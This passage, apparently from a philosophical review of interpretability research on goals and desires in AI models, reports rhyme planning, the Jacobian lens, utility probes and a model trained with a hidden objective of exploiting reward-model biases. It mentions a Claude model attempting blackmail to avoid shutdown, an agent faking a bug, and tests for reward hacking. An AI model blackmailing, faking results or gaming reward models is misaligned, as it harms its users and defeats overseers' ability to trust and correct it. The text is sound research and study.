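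This evidence of a plan comes from both reading and intervention. The model's representation of the planned word also meets all three conditions for an explicit goal for one line. Researchers can distinguish it and replace it, it represents the word the line should end with, and the model uses it to choose the words that lead there. However, they found such representations in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may improvise the rest, or their method may have missed some plans.

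Evidence of rhyme planning varies across other models. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where’s the Plan?*, tested more than ten sizes of model from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In all three families, a linear probe could read the coming rhyme from activations at the line break, and it did so better in larger models. But when they patched those activations, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on them to produce the rhyme. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What’s the plan?*, report changing the rhyme in many models by steering. These results may be compatible, because the pattern added by steering can be stronger than anything the model would produce by itself. Steering can therefore show that a model is able to respond to a planned rhyme without showing that it normally plans one.

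### Words that a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the Jacobian lens, a more general tool that Anthropic has since developed for reading such states. The researchers measure how a small change in one layer's activations would affect the model's output, both immediately and later in the text, and average the effects over a thousand texts. For each word in the model's vocabulary, this gives a pattern of activations that disposes the model to say that word at some point. Comparing these patterns with the model's activations at any moment produces a ranked list of words.

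The list often includes words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens showed "spider". The researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. The lens also showed planned rhymes. After a first line about a soldier marching into the night, it showed "fight", and the model ended its line with "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the ending became "morning light", so the swap also changed the word before the rhyme.

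In another experiment, the researchers read and changed something more like an intention. The model saw a record of past choices between A and B, ending with A, and read that the latest outcome had made it either happy or sad. It had to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch, then answer with a single letter. Before it answered, the lens showed "repeat" if the outcome was happy and "switch" if it was sad. Swapping these patterns reversed the model's choice in both cases. The experiment doesn't show that the model wanted a happy outcome for any reason beyond the prompt.

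It can be hard to tell from the lens whether a word belongs to a goal, because the lens lists concepts without showing how they fit together. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down. The lens showed "leverage", "threat" and "survival". The model might have had survival as a goal, or the words might only have described the story. The researchers removed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggest that the model recognized the scenario as a test, but they didn't remove the words that might indicate a goal. The model then attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before. The removal changed how the model represented its situation, and the result alone doesn't show what the model was after.

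Well-practiced behavior may not depend on these patterns. After the model read a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced its pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and "Victor Hugo" when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in fluent Spanish. Similarly, a model that had learned to flatter users might do so without any state that researchers could read or change with the lens.

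The same researchers found something closer to a goal when they trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on principles such as honesty. The training covered only what the model wrote when someone interrupted its work and asked it to reflect, but its behavior also improved when nobody asked. In one test, the model had to write a progress report after taking over from an agent that had failed to find a software bug and had faked one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the dishonesty of its reports fell from 0.25 to 0.07. After training, the lens also showed more words like "ethical" and "truth" before the model wrote anything. When the researchers removed the patterns for 176 such words, the dishonesty score rose to 0.22, while removing them from the original model made no difference. So these representations helped determine what the model reported. They may have represented honesty as something to aim for,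 or only as a consideration that the model was already disposed to act on.

### A hidden objective

Researchers usually struggle to check whether they have correctly identified a goal that a model learned in training, because nobody knows the right answer. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues avoided this problem by giving a model an objective and asking others to find it. The objective was to do whatever reward models score highly. Reward models are networks that score a language model's answers during training, and they can have biases that the language model learns to exploit.

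Marks and colleagues first trained the model on invented documents about a study that had supposedly discovered a list of these biases. They then trained it to exploit some of them, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and penalized it for mentioning the biases. The model also began to exploit biases on the list that it hadn't been trained to exploit. For example, it started ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, because the list included a supposed preference for such verses. Separate habits for each trained bias wouldn't explain this, so the model had learned something more general.

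Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. Their methods included searching the model's features with a sparse autoencoder, trying to trick it into revealing the objective, and looking through its training data. The team that failed could talk to the model but had no access to its activations or training data.

Other researchers at Anthropic then studied how the objective worked inside the model. They found a feature that represented the biases as the invented documents described them. They gave the model 100 short questions and remarks, and the feature was active in all 100 when they formatted these as a chat with an assistant, but in only one without the chat format.

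They then suppressed this feature along with several related ones, and the probability that the model would add a verse about its poem fell from about 48 to 12 percent. Another bias on the list was to advise calling the emergency services whenever the law came up. After the suppression, the share of the model's answers about law schools that included this advice fell from 42 to 6 percent. The researchers had not trained the model to do either, so the features helped it apply what it had read to new cases.

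By contrast, when asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate" mostly through features for recipes and herbs that didn't depend on the bias features. Training had apparently produced a direct habit of recommending chocolate alongside the more general objective. The general objective still mattered, because suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables". Rats can likewise press a lever both out of habit and to get the pellets.

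This is some of the best evidence, from both reading and intervention, that training can give a language model an end that is represented inside it. Strictly speaking, though, the feature represents what reward models score highly, which is information relevant to the objective, rather than the aim of getting high scores. A woman who forgot what her mother liked would stop buying her the right presents, though she might still want to please her. The best reason to think the feature is part of an end is that it is active in every chat, even when it is irrelevant to the question. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a similar result from reading alone. In the model with the hidden objective, the lens showed "reward" and "bias" even when the prompt was to multiply 17 by 23. It showed neither word in a version without the objective.

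The model was also an unusually easy case, because the documents gave it a concept of reward-model biases before it learned to act on them. A goal that a model picks up in ordinary training may not match any concept researchers would think to look for.

### Preferences between outcomes

Researchers can ask a model to choose between many possible outcomes and see whether its choices form a pattern, rather than look for one particular goal. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this with 23 language models and 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They gave each model two outcomes at a time, required it to answer "A" or "B", and presented each pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for a letter.

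They then looked for a set of utilities, numbers for how much a model values each outcome, that would predict its choices. They treated each utility as varying randomly around an average μ with a variance σ². The probability that the model prefers x to y is then

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the averages are equal, the probability is one half, and it rises toward 1 as x's average pulls ahead. A model that chose haphazardly would fit no set of utilities well.

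Larger models' preferences fit a utility function better. The largest models had circular preferences, preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, in fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples. When answering freely, they chose their highest-ranked outcome more than 60 percent of the time. Linear probes could predict the utilities from a model's activations for a single outcome, and did so more accurately in larger models. The probes only read activations, without changing them, and they concern preferences. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the models have value systems, but a model can choose consistently without using stored utilities, just as Friedman's billiards player needn't calculate any angles.

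Later papers question how much we can learn from these preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) argues that an answer of a single token (a word or part of one) reflects quick associations, not deliberation. Mazeika and colleagues had checked that their results held when the questions were translated, reworded or otherwise changed in form, but *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) argues that the setting in which people use a model can reshape its preferences. This matters to a dispositionalist because a preference that appears only in a questionnaire is a much narrower disposition than a desire.

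The preferences may also have little influence on what models do. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that utilities fitted to seven newer models predicted their choices between new pairs of outcomes with 94.4 percent accuracy on average, but it also reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behavior. Under the action-based theory of desire, a ranking that a model states is not a set of desires if the model never acts on it.

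Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, tied preferences more closely to action by asking models to choose which of two tasks to carry out. They fitted utilities to the choices and trained a linear probe to predict those utilities from the models' activations. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B (1 would be perfect). A probe trained on another network's encoding of the task descriptions predicted the utilities less well, so the models' activations seem to represent more than each task's subject matter.

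The researchers then steered Gemma by adding the probe's pattern to the activations for one task and subtracting it from those for the other. With the strongest steering they report, Gemma chose the favored task about 99 percent of the time, and it chose that same task only about 1 percent of the time when they reversed the signs. Random patterns of the same size had no effect. Steering had no comparable effect in Qwen, so the evidence there comes only from the probe's predictions, although it had predicted Qwen's utilities better than Gemma's.

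Even in Gemma, the pattern is more like the chosen value cells in a monkey's brain than like a destination mark. It seems to represent how favorable a task is, not what the task would achieve. It also distinguished true statements from false ones, which suggests it may be a broad signal of approval. When the researchers told Gemma to play an evil character, harmful tasks scored higher on the pattern than harmless ones, so the scores depend at least partly on the role the model is playing.

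## When does a goal-like feature count as a desire?

Suppose researchers find that a pattern that represents war is active inside an AI system. The system may believe that a war has broken out, or it may be trying to start one. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, uses examples like this to argue that, besides knowing which concepts a system is using, we need to know how it combines them into thoughts and whether it believes those thoughts, wants them to be true or is just supposing them.

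In another of Chalmers's examples, features for killing and for people are both active. The system might be representing an order to kill people or a ban on killing them. Even a feature for a whole thought would not settle whether the system has a belief or a goal. A system that represents a certain group of people as unsuccessful might believe that they are, or might be aiming to make them unsuccessful.

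Changing a feature and observing the effect doesn't always show whether the feature counts as a desire. When researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model talked about the bridge obsessively, but that is little evidence that it wanted anything to do with the bridge. Another feature was active when the model was flattering someone. Chalmers points out that a system can flatter people without having a concept of flattery, so this feature might reflect a disposition rather than a goal.

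A single feature can also serve different functions. Injecting the "rabbit" feature set a poem's rhyme only at the line break, so the model's use of the feature at that point makes it a plan.

Probes are also limited because researchers need the right answers to train them. They can check where the pieces are on a game board, but they have no independent record of a system's goals. Chalmers suggests that some features might stand for attitudes, such as having something as a goal, and that a network might link them to contents. A model makes a similar link when it reads that Greg lives in Italy, giving the patterns for "Greg" and "Italy" matching values in one part of its activations. A "goal" feature could be linked to "war" in the same way, though Chalmers didn't think published work had clearly shown this.

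### Six tests

Arghal and colleagues note that there is no established method for attributing goals to AI agents. Six tests would help distinguish a desire from other states that involve the same concepts.

For a goal-like feature to count as a desire, its content has to be an end, meaning something that could come about, such as the parcel being at the pharmacy. "Pharmacy" alone isn't an end, since a robot could be heading for the pharmacy, avoiding it or just passing it. The planner's destination mark meets this condition because of where it is stored, since the program treats any place marked there as the place to reach.

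The system also has to use the state in choosing what to do, since a state it ignores doesn't incline it toward anything.

To count as a desire, a goal-like state has to work together with beliefs, so that if the beliefs change, the means change too. When Nora wants tea, she goes to the kitchen if she thinks there is some there, and to the shop if she thinks it has run out. A reflex would send her to the kitchen either way. Chalmers thinks that doing what you believe will get you what you desire is plausibly part of what believing and desiring are. Researchers can test for this by editing a belief. In an experiment Chalmers describes, they altered a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. If an agent with the goal of getting a customer to the tower booked a flight to Rome after such an edit, its goal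 would be working with its beliefs.

To count as a desire, a goal-like state should support several routes to the same end. Ward (2026) argues that a state that guides action is a representation if it helps explain how a system reaches a particular outcome under varying internal or external conditions. If a machine can reach the outcome in only one way, a fixed series of movements explains its success just as well.

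To count as a desire, a goal-like state has to persist for as long as the end matters. Someone who stopped wanting tea whenever the kettle was out of sight would rarely get any. How long that is varies, since a rhyme matters for one line and a career for decades. The state needn't be active throughout. Chalmers distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment, which a network would hold in its activations, from inactive ones, which it would hold in its weights.

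Finally, the goal has to be the system's own, meaning that the system is acting to bring the end about and not only modeling a user or character who would. A novelist writing about a poisoner has to represent what the poisoner wants, and uses this in choosing sentences, but doesn't want anyone dead. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that a language model can infer the goals of whoever is likely to have written a text, and that its representations of those goals influence how it continues the text. A system can still adopt someone else's goal as its own, just as a waiter can want to bring soup because a customer asked for it.

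### What each theory requires

For representationalists, a desire must be a state that passes the tests of content, use and ownership. Fodor would add the belief test, because he thinks desires cause actions by combining with beliefs. Having several routes to a goal and persisting for a long time are good evidence of a desire, but representationalists needn't require them. For example, a thirsty prisoner with one tap wants water despite having only one way to get it.

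Dispositionalists and interpretationists can apply the tests of belief, routes and persistence to the behavior of the whole system, so they don't need any inner state to pass them. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) quotes Robert Stalnaker's version of the action-based definition of desire, which a large enough bundle of dispositions could meet. On Schwitzgebel's account, though, a system could pass all six tests and still be only a borderline case, because none of them checks whether it feels anything.

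Whose desire it is matters on these theories too. An interpretationist could ask whether a model's behavior makes more sense if the model itself wants revenge or if it is playing a character who does.

### How the features found so far do

| Test | Cheese channels in the maze network | Goal-word features in robots | Rhyme features | Bias features in the model with a hidden objective | Utility probes |
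|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the content an end? | Doubtful: where the cheese is | Partly: which object or place | Yes: how the line will end | Doubtful: what reward models score highly | No: how favorable an option is |
| Does the system use it in choosing? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes in Gemma, not shown in Qwen |
| Do the means change with beliefs? | Partly: the route depends on the walls | Not directly tested | Not directly tested | Yes: it exploited biases it had only read about | Not tested |
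| Does it support several routes? | Yes, in different mazes | Not directly tested | Yes: different lines lead to the same word | Yes: poems, recipes, legal advice | Not tested |
| Does it persist? | Probably only while the cheese is in view | While the instruction or edit lasts | Yes, for one line | Yes, in every chat tested | Not tested |
| Is the goal the system's own? | Yes | Yes, adopted from the user | Partly: the user asks for a rhyme, the model picks the word | It belongs to the assistant the model plays | Doubtful: it varies with the role |

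The hidden objective best meets the criterion of flexible pursuit. The model used what it had read about reward models to find new ways of scoring highly, as we would expect if it had beliefs about reward models' biases and aimed for a high score. But the bias features look more like those beliefs than like the aim. The aim might be in some other state, or it might be only a disposition to act on whatever the features represent.

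The cheese channels raise the same problem. To test whether they encode a goal or only information, researchers could train a network to reach the cheese in mazes with a green border and avoid it in mazes with a red one. If the same channels tracked the cheese in both kinds of maze, they would represent its location, and something else would determine whether the network sought it.

The bias features were active almost only in chats, so the objective seems to belong to the assistant character and not to everything the model writes. It could still count as the model's desire, because if the model plays this character in nearly all its dealings with people, the character's goals are the ones that affect them. The preferences that Gilg and colleagues studied are harder to treat as Gemma's own, because they changed when Gemma played an evil character.

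### Marks of intention

An intention is more demanding than a desire because, as Bratman argued, it settles what someone is going to do. The philosopher Iwan Williams asks how close language models come in the paper *Intention-like representations in language models?*, and discusses the answer in an interview, the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Iwan Williams*. Williams looks for five marks of intention:

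- It has a directive function, which means that its job is to change the world and not to describe it.
- It can concern the distant future.
- It can be abstract, like an intention to get a well-paid job, which leaves open which job.
- It involves commitment, which rules out incompatible options and resists reconsideration.
- It plays a part in planning, by prompting further intentions about the means.

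Williams applies these marks to the rhyme features and to function vectors, which Eric Todd and colleagues described in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2024). If a prompt lists "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up", a model will usually continue with "down". Todd and colleagues extracted a pattern of activations that helps it do so. When they added this pattern while a model was processing only the word "common", the model answered "rare". The pattern represents the task of giving the opposite and also makes the model perform it.

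Williams finds that both candidates can be abstract and can concern words several steps ahead. The rhyme features also show signs of planning, since a feature for rhyming with "it" activates features for particular rhyming words. Williams is less certain that the candidates have a directive function. A model produces no words while it is still processing a prompt, so the same features might only describe the text. Williams also notes that on some views, a state has a function only if it exists because of what it does, as hearts exist because they pump blood. A model trained only to predict other people's text may have acquired these features because they help with prediction, and their ability to guide its own writing may be a side effect.

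The case is weakest on commitment. At the end of the poem's first line, the features for "rabbit", "habit" and "grab it" are all active, and all seem to influence the next line. The model then assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the system picks one partly by chance, so the line might end with "rabbit" in seven runs out of ten and with another rhyme in the rest. A person can want to spend the same holiday in Denmark and in Thailand but wouldn't normally intend to do both. Williams accepts that some other representation may settle the choice, but suspects that these networks work by biasing the outcome.

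Desires often compete, so none of this counts against calling the candidate rhymes desires. They could be very brief rival desires, even if the model never intends any one of them.

### Backup plans and rival attitudes

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) doubt that the competing rhymes show a lack of commitment. People often choose a way of carrying out a plan that leaves a backup open. Someone driving to a restaurant that may be full might take the road that passes another one. In the same way, "habit" might influence the line because it is the model's fallback. They don't claim that "habit" is a fallback, only that studying the features in isolation can't rule it out.

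A fallback, though, should take over only when the first plan fails. The model did switch to "habit" when researchers suppressed "rabbit", but it would also have done so if the two words were merely competing. If the model sometimes ends the line with "habit" even when nothing has gone wrong with "rabbit", that looks more like an unresolved competition than a backup plan.

One objection to probes is that they can't separate attitudes with similar effects, such as believing something and merely accepting it, which means treating it as settled for the purpose of acting. A lawyer preparing a defense may accept that the client is innocent without believing it. A probe that detects what a system treats as true could respond to both states. To tell them apart, we have to vary the evidence and the stakes, because belief should follow the evidence in every setting, while acceptance changes with the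 stakes. Similarly, we would have to vary the setting to distinguish a model that wants to win an argument from one that argues because a user told it to.

Friedman and Duede want researchers to begin by observing behavior in many settings. They compare this to biology, where nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. With a language model, researchers could vary the training, standing instructions, prompts, available tools, and how much of the conversation the model can see.

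Function vectors illustrate why testing a feature in one setting isn't enough. Todd and colleagues found that the vectors still worked in contexts unlike those they came from. But Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found that vectors extracted from open-ended questions are nearly orthogonal to those extracted from multiple-choice questions for the same concept, meaning they point in almost unrelated directions. What looks like one state for "give the opposite" may therefore be several, each suited to one format. The study also found other patterns that are more stable across formats, so a shared representation may exist alongside the ones that most strongly affect the answers.

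The charge is strongest against probes used alone and weaker against interventions, which researchers can repeat in different settings. Behavioral tests are also limited, as the two delivery robots show. Friedman and Duede accept that looking inside models is worthwhile, but don't think it can provide most of the explanation.

### Are the dispositions robust?

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust internal representations. They leave open whether the models have robust dispositions to act, which nearly every theory of belief and desire requires in some form.

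Evidence offered for representations includes a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. Probes could read the contents of each square from the network's activations with an error rate of 1.7 percent. Chalmers adds that when the network's representation of a square was changed, the network changed its moves to suit the altered board.

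The best evidence of dispositions that Goldstein and Levinstein discuss comes from coding agents, which divide a large task into parts, write and test code, and try something else when a plan fails. The tests of belief and routes require this kind of behavior. But Goldstein and Levinstein see several complications. Users set the agents' goals, each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and the agents' behavior may come from a mix of training and instructions with no clear order of priority.

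The first two complications don't seem serious. A waiter's goals also come from customers, and a desire that lasts for one session is still a desire. Some agents, such as those in Park and colleagues' simulated town, also store memories between sessions.

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the claim that a model has desires, since a small change in a prompt can greatly change what the model does. They suggest two replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own desires, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Or a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the different behavior. The second reply would need independent support, because almost anything a helpful model does could count as an attempt to please.

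They expect the question to be easier for representationalists, because researchers have complete access to a model's internal states. Friedman and Duede reply that perfect access may be neither sufficient nor necessary to establish whether a model has desires.

### Do models choose what they say motivates them?

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence of stable dispositions. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues asked five models, the most capable of them GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 tasks. The ratings were consistent, with an average correlation of 0.88 between two separate attempts. Coding tasks tended to score high, and repetitive ones, such as counting to a billion, scored low.

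In separate sessions, the researchers offered the models pairs of tasks and told them to choose one and do it. Models tended to choose the task they had rated higher. The chosen task had been rated 12 points higher on average when a model made the same choice twice, but the ratings didn't differ significantly when it switched. However, the researchers stopped the models as soon as they had chosen, so the experiment doesn't show that the models would have carried out the task, or persisted if something got in the way.

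In another part of the study, the models attempted tasks and another language model graded their work. The models' earlier ratings of the tasks correlated at 0.31 with the effort the grader saw in the answers and at 0.33 with overall performance. These correlations are modest, and ability could explain part of them. Models gave higher ratings to tasks they thought they could do well, and they would probably do better work on those tasks whether or not they wanted to do them.

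Nahum and colleagues also added sentences to the prompts. Offering a $1,000 reward raised the ratings and made the models more likely to choose a task. Telling them that a task was probably too hard and that "there is no point in trying hard" lowered the ratings, the effort and the quality of the work. Encouraging sentences had mixed effects on effort and quality. The prompt therefore affects both what models report and what they do, but a model told there is no point in trying hard may just be following a hint about how much to write.

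The study measured only behavior, so it can't show whether any inner state represents what the models are motivated to do. For a dispositionalist, the stable ratings and matching choices are a small part of the pattern that would count as a desire, and they narrow the charge of instability. They are weaker evidence that the motivation is the models' own. The models reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, though human participants had expected a typical person to be keen on this and an AI system not to be. Nahum and colleagues suggest that models may learn about human motivation from text about people, in which case the high rating may only reflect what a person would say.

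## What does a failed search for a goal show?

Suppose researchers search a trained delivery robot's network for an explicit goal and don't find one. The robot may have only a disposition bundle, or it may have a goal that the search missed. To decide between these explanations, we need to know how often such searches miss real goals and how often they seem to find goals that aren't there.

### Missing a goal that is there

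A search can fail because researchers look in the wrong layer. This would have happened with the robot network π0.5 if they had tested the goal word only in a middle layer. Arghal and colleagues may have had the same problem in their text mazes, where patching one layer at a time never changed the model's move.

The network may also encode its goal in a form that the probe can't read. On some of those mazes, a linear probe missed much of the map that a nonlinear one could decode.

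A search can also fail because researchers look for the wrong concept or test the model on the wrong kind of text. If they had looked for a goal of pleasing users in the model with the hidden objective, they might have found nothing, because the model's features were about reward models. They might also have missed the objective if they had tested the model on plain text, since the main feature was active almost only in chats.

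Switching off the state that represents a goal may have no effect if the network has a backup. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes how redundant pathways can compensate for a part that researchers remove, which some call the hydra effect. A robot with two copies of its destination would still reach the pharmacy after losing either one.

### Finding a goal that isn't there

The paper's title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis, they found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. They had deliberately tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

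*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports an experiment on BERT, a language model, with random weights in place of trained ones. Given the network's activations for 300 sentences from film reviews, a probe could tell favorable reviews from unfavorable ones better than chance. The network had learned nothing about films, but a random network can scramble a sentence without destroying the information in it, and the probe can learn to use the information that remains.

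A probe can find information that a trained network doesn't use, as with the next target in Sokoban. Interventions can also mislead, since a patch may activate a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. And a state that affects behavior may record where something is rather than mark it as the place to reach.

One safeguard is to run the same search on a copy of the network with random weights. The paper calls this a low bar. For goals, a better comparison would be a network trained to follow cues. If the search also appears to find a destination in that network, it can't distinguish a planner from a cue-follower.

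### How much should the result change our minds?

In a hypothetical group of 100 trained robots, 50 have explicit goals. A search detects a goal in 40 percent of the robots that have one and raises a false alarm in 10 percent of those that don't. It reports goals in 25 robots, 20 correctly and 5 wrongly. Of the 75 robots in which it finds nothing, 30 have explicit goals.

Bayes' rule gives the same results for a single robot. If the probability of an explicit goal is 0.5 before the search, then after a failed search it is

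(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.40,

and after a successful one it is

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.80.

A failed search changes the probability that there is a goal much less than a successful one does, because this search usually fails whether or not there is a goal. If it detected 95 percent of real goals, a failure would lower the probability to about 0.05. Repeating a weak search helps only if the second attempt could succeed where the first went wrong, so searching the same wrong layer twice adds little.

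These rates are invented for illustration. Researchers could estimate real ones by planting goals in some networks, as Marks and colleagues did with the hidden objective, and training others to have none. Even then, the rates might not hold for goals that arise in ordinary training.

The probabilities of 0.40 and 0.80 are that the robot has an explicit goal, and we need a theory of desire to get from these to the probability that it wants to reach the pharmacy. Suppose we are sure that the robot has all the dispositions that wanting to reach the pharmacy could require. A dispositionalist will then be sure that it wants to, whatever the result of the search. A representationalist who thinks an explicit goal is both necessary and sufficient here will put the probability that it wants to at 0.40 after a failure and 0.80 after a success. Someone who thinks the two theories equally likely should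 start at 0.75, and move to 0.70 after a failure or 0.90 after a success.

In practice we seldom know all of a robot's dispositions. A dispositionalist could learn from the search too, because a robot with a destination mark is more likely to cope with a closed corridor.

### Reading tasks from raw weights

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) draw a strong conclusion from a failed search for goals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks were to sort points into two groups, whose positions and spreads differed between the tasks. Linear and nonlinear classifiers, given the networks' raw weights, identified which task each network had learned no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the classifiers may be limited, but they think the deeper reason is that "goals are not directly encoded."

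Raw weights are hard to read, whether or not a network has goals, because the order of the neurons in a hidden layer is arbitrary. Ten neurons can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders without changing what the network does, so the number in a given position can play different roles in different networks. Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning*, compared ways around this problem. Each of their networks reproduced one image of a handwritten digit, and a classifier had to identify the digit. With only summary statistics of the weights, the classifier was right 40 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. A method that accounted for the arbitrary order was right 92 percent of the time. Running each network on 128 chosen inputs and examining its outputs raised this to 98.4 percent.

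Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Probes Suffice*, also used the activations in the hidden layers, and reached 98.6 percent. They proved that for one class of networks, activations are almost always enough to determine every weight if the number of inputs is one more than the number of neurons in the widest layer. So researchers who fail to read something from the weights may still be able to read it from the activations.

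Even simple classifiers can sometimes extract information about a network's training from its raw weights. *MLDS* (2021) reports that one such classifier identified the dataset a network had been trained on with 100 percent accuracy when there were five candidates, and 46 percent when there were a hundred. In *Classifying the classifier*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) used a small run of consecutive weights to tell a good deal about how a network had been trained. These traces of training aren't explicit goals, but they show that Rajcic and Søgaard's result doesn't hold for weights in general.

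Researchers can also tell the networks apart simply by running them, provided the two tasks call for different boundaries between the groups. Networks trained on different tasks will then sort some points differently. If one boundary works for both tasks, the same network could have come from either, and there may be no difference to find.

We can infer even less about agents from this result. These networks sorted points and had no actions to choose, so they didn't need to represent a goal. In an agent that takes instructions, the weights stay the same whichever goal it is pursuing, so inside the network only the activations can show which goal that is, as they did in π0.5.

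### Different mechanisms, and goals outside the head

Rajcic and Søgaard also give two arguments that don't depend on their experiment. One is multiple realizability, which means that different mechanisms can do the same job. Two systems might pursue cheese through different mechanisms, and a single system might have several. A probe trained on some cheese-seekers could therefore fail on others.

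This is a good reason to distrust a universal goal detector, but researchers can instead study each network separately, as they did with the maze and Sokoban networks. One hospital robot might store its destination as coordinates and another as a room number, and an engineer could find and change both. Researchers may need to search a single network several times if it represents the same goal differently in different settings.

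Their other argument is that an agent's surroundings partly determine what its goal is. A mouse may be searching for cheese but be aware only of looking for something yellow. An astronaut heading for the Evening Star is heading for Venus, whether or not she knows it. Externalism is the philosophical view that mental contents depend partly on the world. If it is true, someone who knew everything about the inside of an agent might still not know what it wanted.

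Chalmers suggests that researchers can deal with this either by including facts about the surroundings when they interpret the network, or by describing only the part of the content that doesn't depend on the surroundings, such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". In the planner's case, the first approach would mean consulting the hospital's floor plan. The mark an engineer finds inside the robot might be just a pair of coordinates, and the engineer would need the floor plan to know that they refer to the pharmacy.

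Rajcic and Søgaard also cite the study of mice whose neurons tracked progress toward the next reward, as evidence that animals needn't represent a goal to reach it. The study only partly supports this claim, because other cells seemed to store memories of particular places that predicted where the mouse would go next.

### Could a system think without showing it inside?

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ChatGPT has beliefs, desires and other mental states, but they don't think research on its inner workings can establish this. In their view, finding an internal representation is neither necessary nor sufficient for showing that a system has a mental state.

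To show that it isn't necessary, Cappelen and Dever imagine a speaker whose brain has a "Chomsky module", a part that contains the rules of grammar. The speaker rarely uses it to produce sentences and instead adapts remembered ones, while the module occasionally checks the results and corrects the shortcuts. Cappelen and Dever think this speaker is still following the rules, although someone who scanned the speaker's brain during a conversation would find only the shortcuts. The module doesn't even have to be in the speaker's head, since a linguist who made the same corrections would do just as well.

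In a similar case for desire, a planner writes a cue-follower's rules and occasionally revises them. The planner's destination, the pharmacy, explains why the cue-follower has those rules, even if the planner is now in another building. A dispositionalist could say that the cue-follower wants to reach the pharmacy if its dispositions are flexible enough. But the cue-follower still has no explicit goal of its own. The argument therefore shows that a system may have a desire even when a search finds no goal in it, but the search could still be evidence about whether the system has an explicit goal.

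Cappelen and Dever use the example of a network that identifies animals to show that finding a representation isn't sufficient. Researchers find the image that most strongly activates one of the network's neurons, see that it looks like a dog's snout, and conclude that the neuron detects snouts. But the image is only an arrangement of pixels, and the researchers are the ones who called it a snout. If neurons arranged in the shape of Argentina lit up whenever you thought about Aristotle, that wouldn't show you were thinking about Argentina.

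The best reply is that researchers can test for more than resemblance. Chalmers notes that, on many theories, a mental state's content depends on what information the state carries, how the system uses it, or both. If the neuron responds to real snouts from many angles, and activating it makes the network more likely to answer "dog", then it has a connection to snouts that doesn't depend on the researchers' label. The Argentina pattern would fail both tests, because it doesn't respond to Argentina or affect what the person thinks or does about the country.

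Which tests are right is still a philosophical question, and Cappelen and Dever accept that findings about a network's insides, combined with philosophical argument, could support conclusions about its mind. The reply also works better for concrete features such as snouts than for abstract goals. Chalmers says information is a poor guide to the content of concepts such as democracy, and the way such concepts are used often leaves their content indeterminate too.

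### What behavior alone can establish

Researchers can also measure how strongly a system pursues an end without looking inside it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, based their measure on Dennett's idea that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps predict what it does. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. In simplified notation, it is

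MEG = max E[Σ (log p(D) − log(1/n))].

Here D is a decision the system makes, n is the number of options it had, and p(D) is the probability that a model of a goal-seeker gave to that decision. The sum runs over all decisions, and E is the average over the system's behavior. The modeled goal-seeker can be more or less successful, and at each level of success it is otherwise as random as possible. The "max" means researchers use the level that best predicts the real system.

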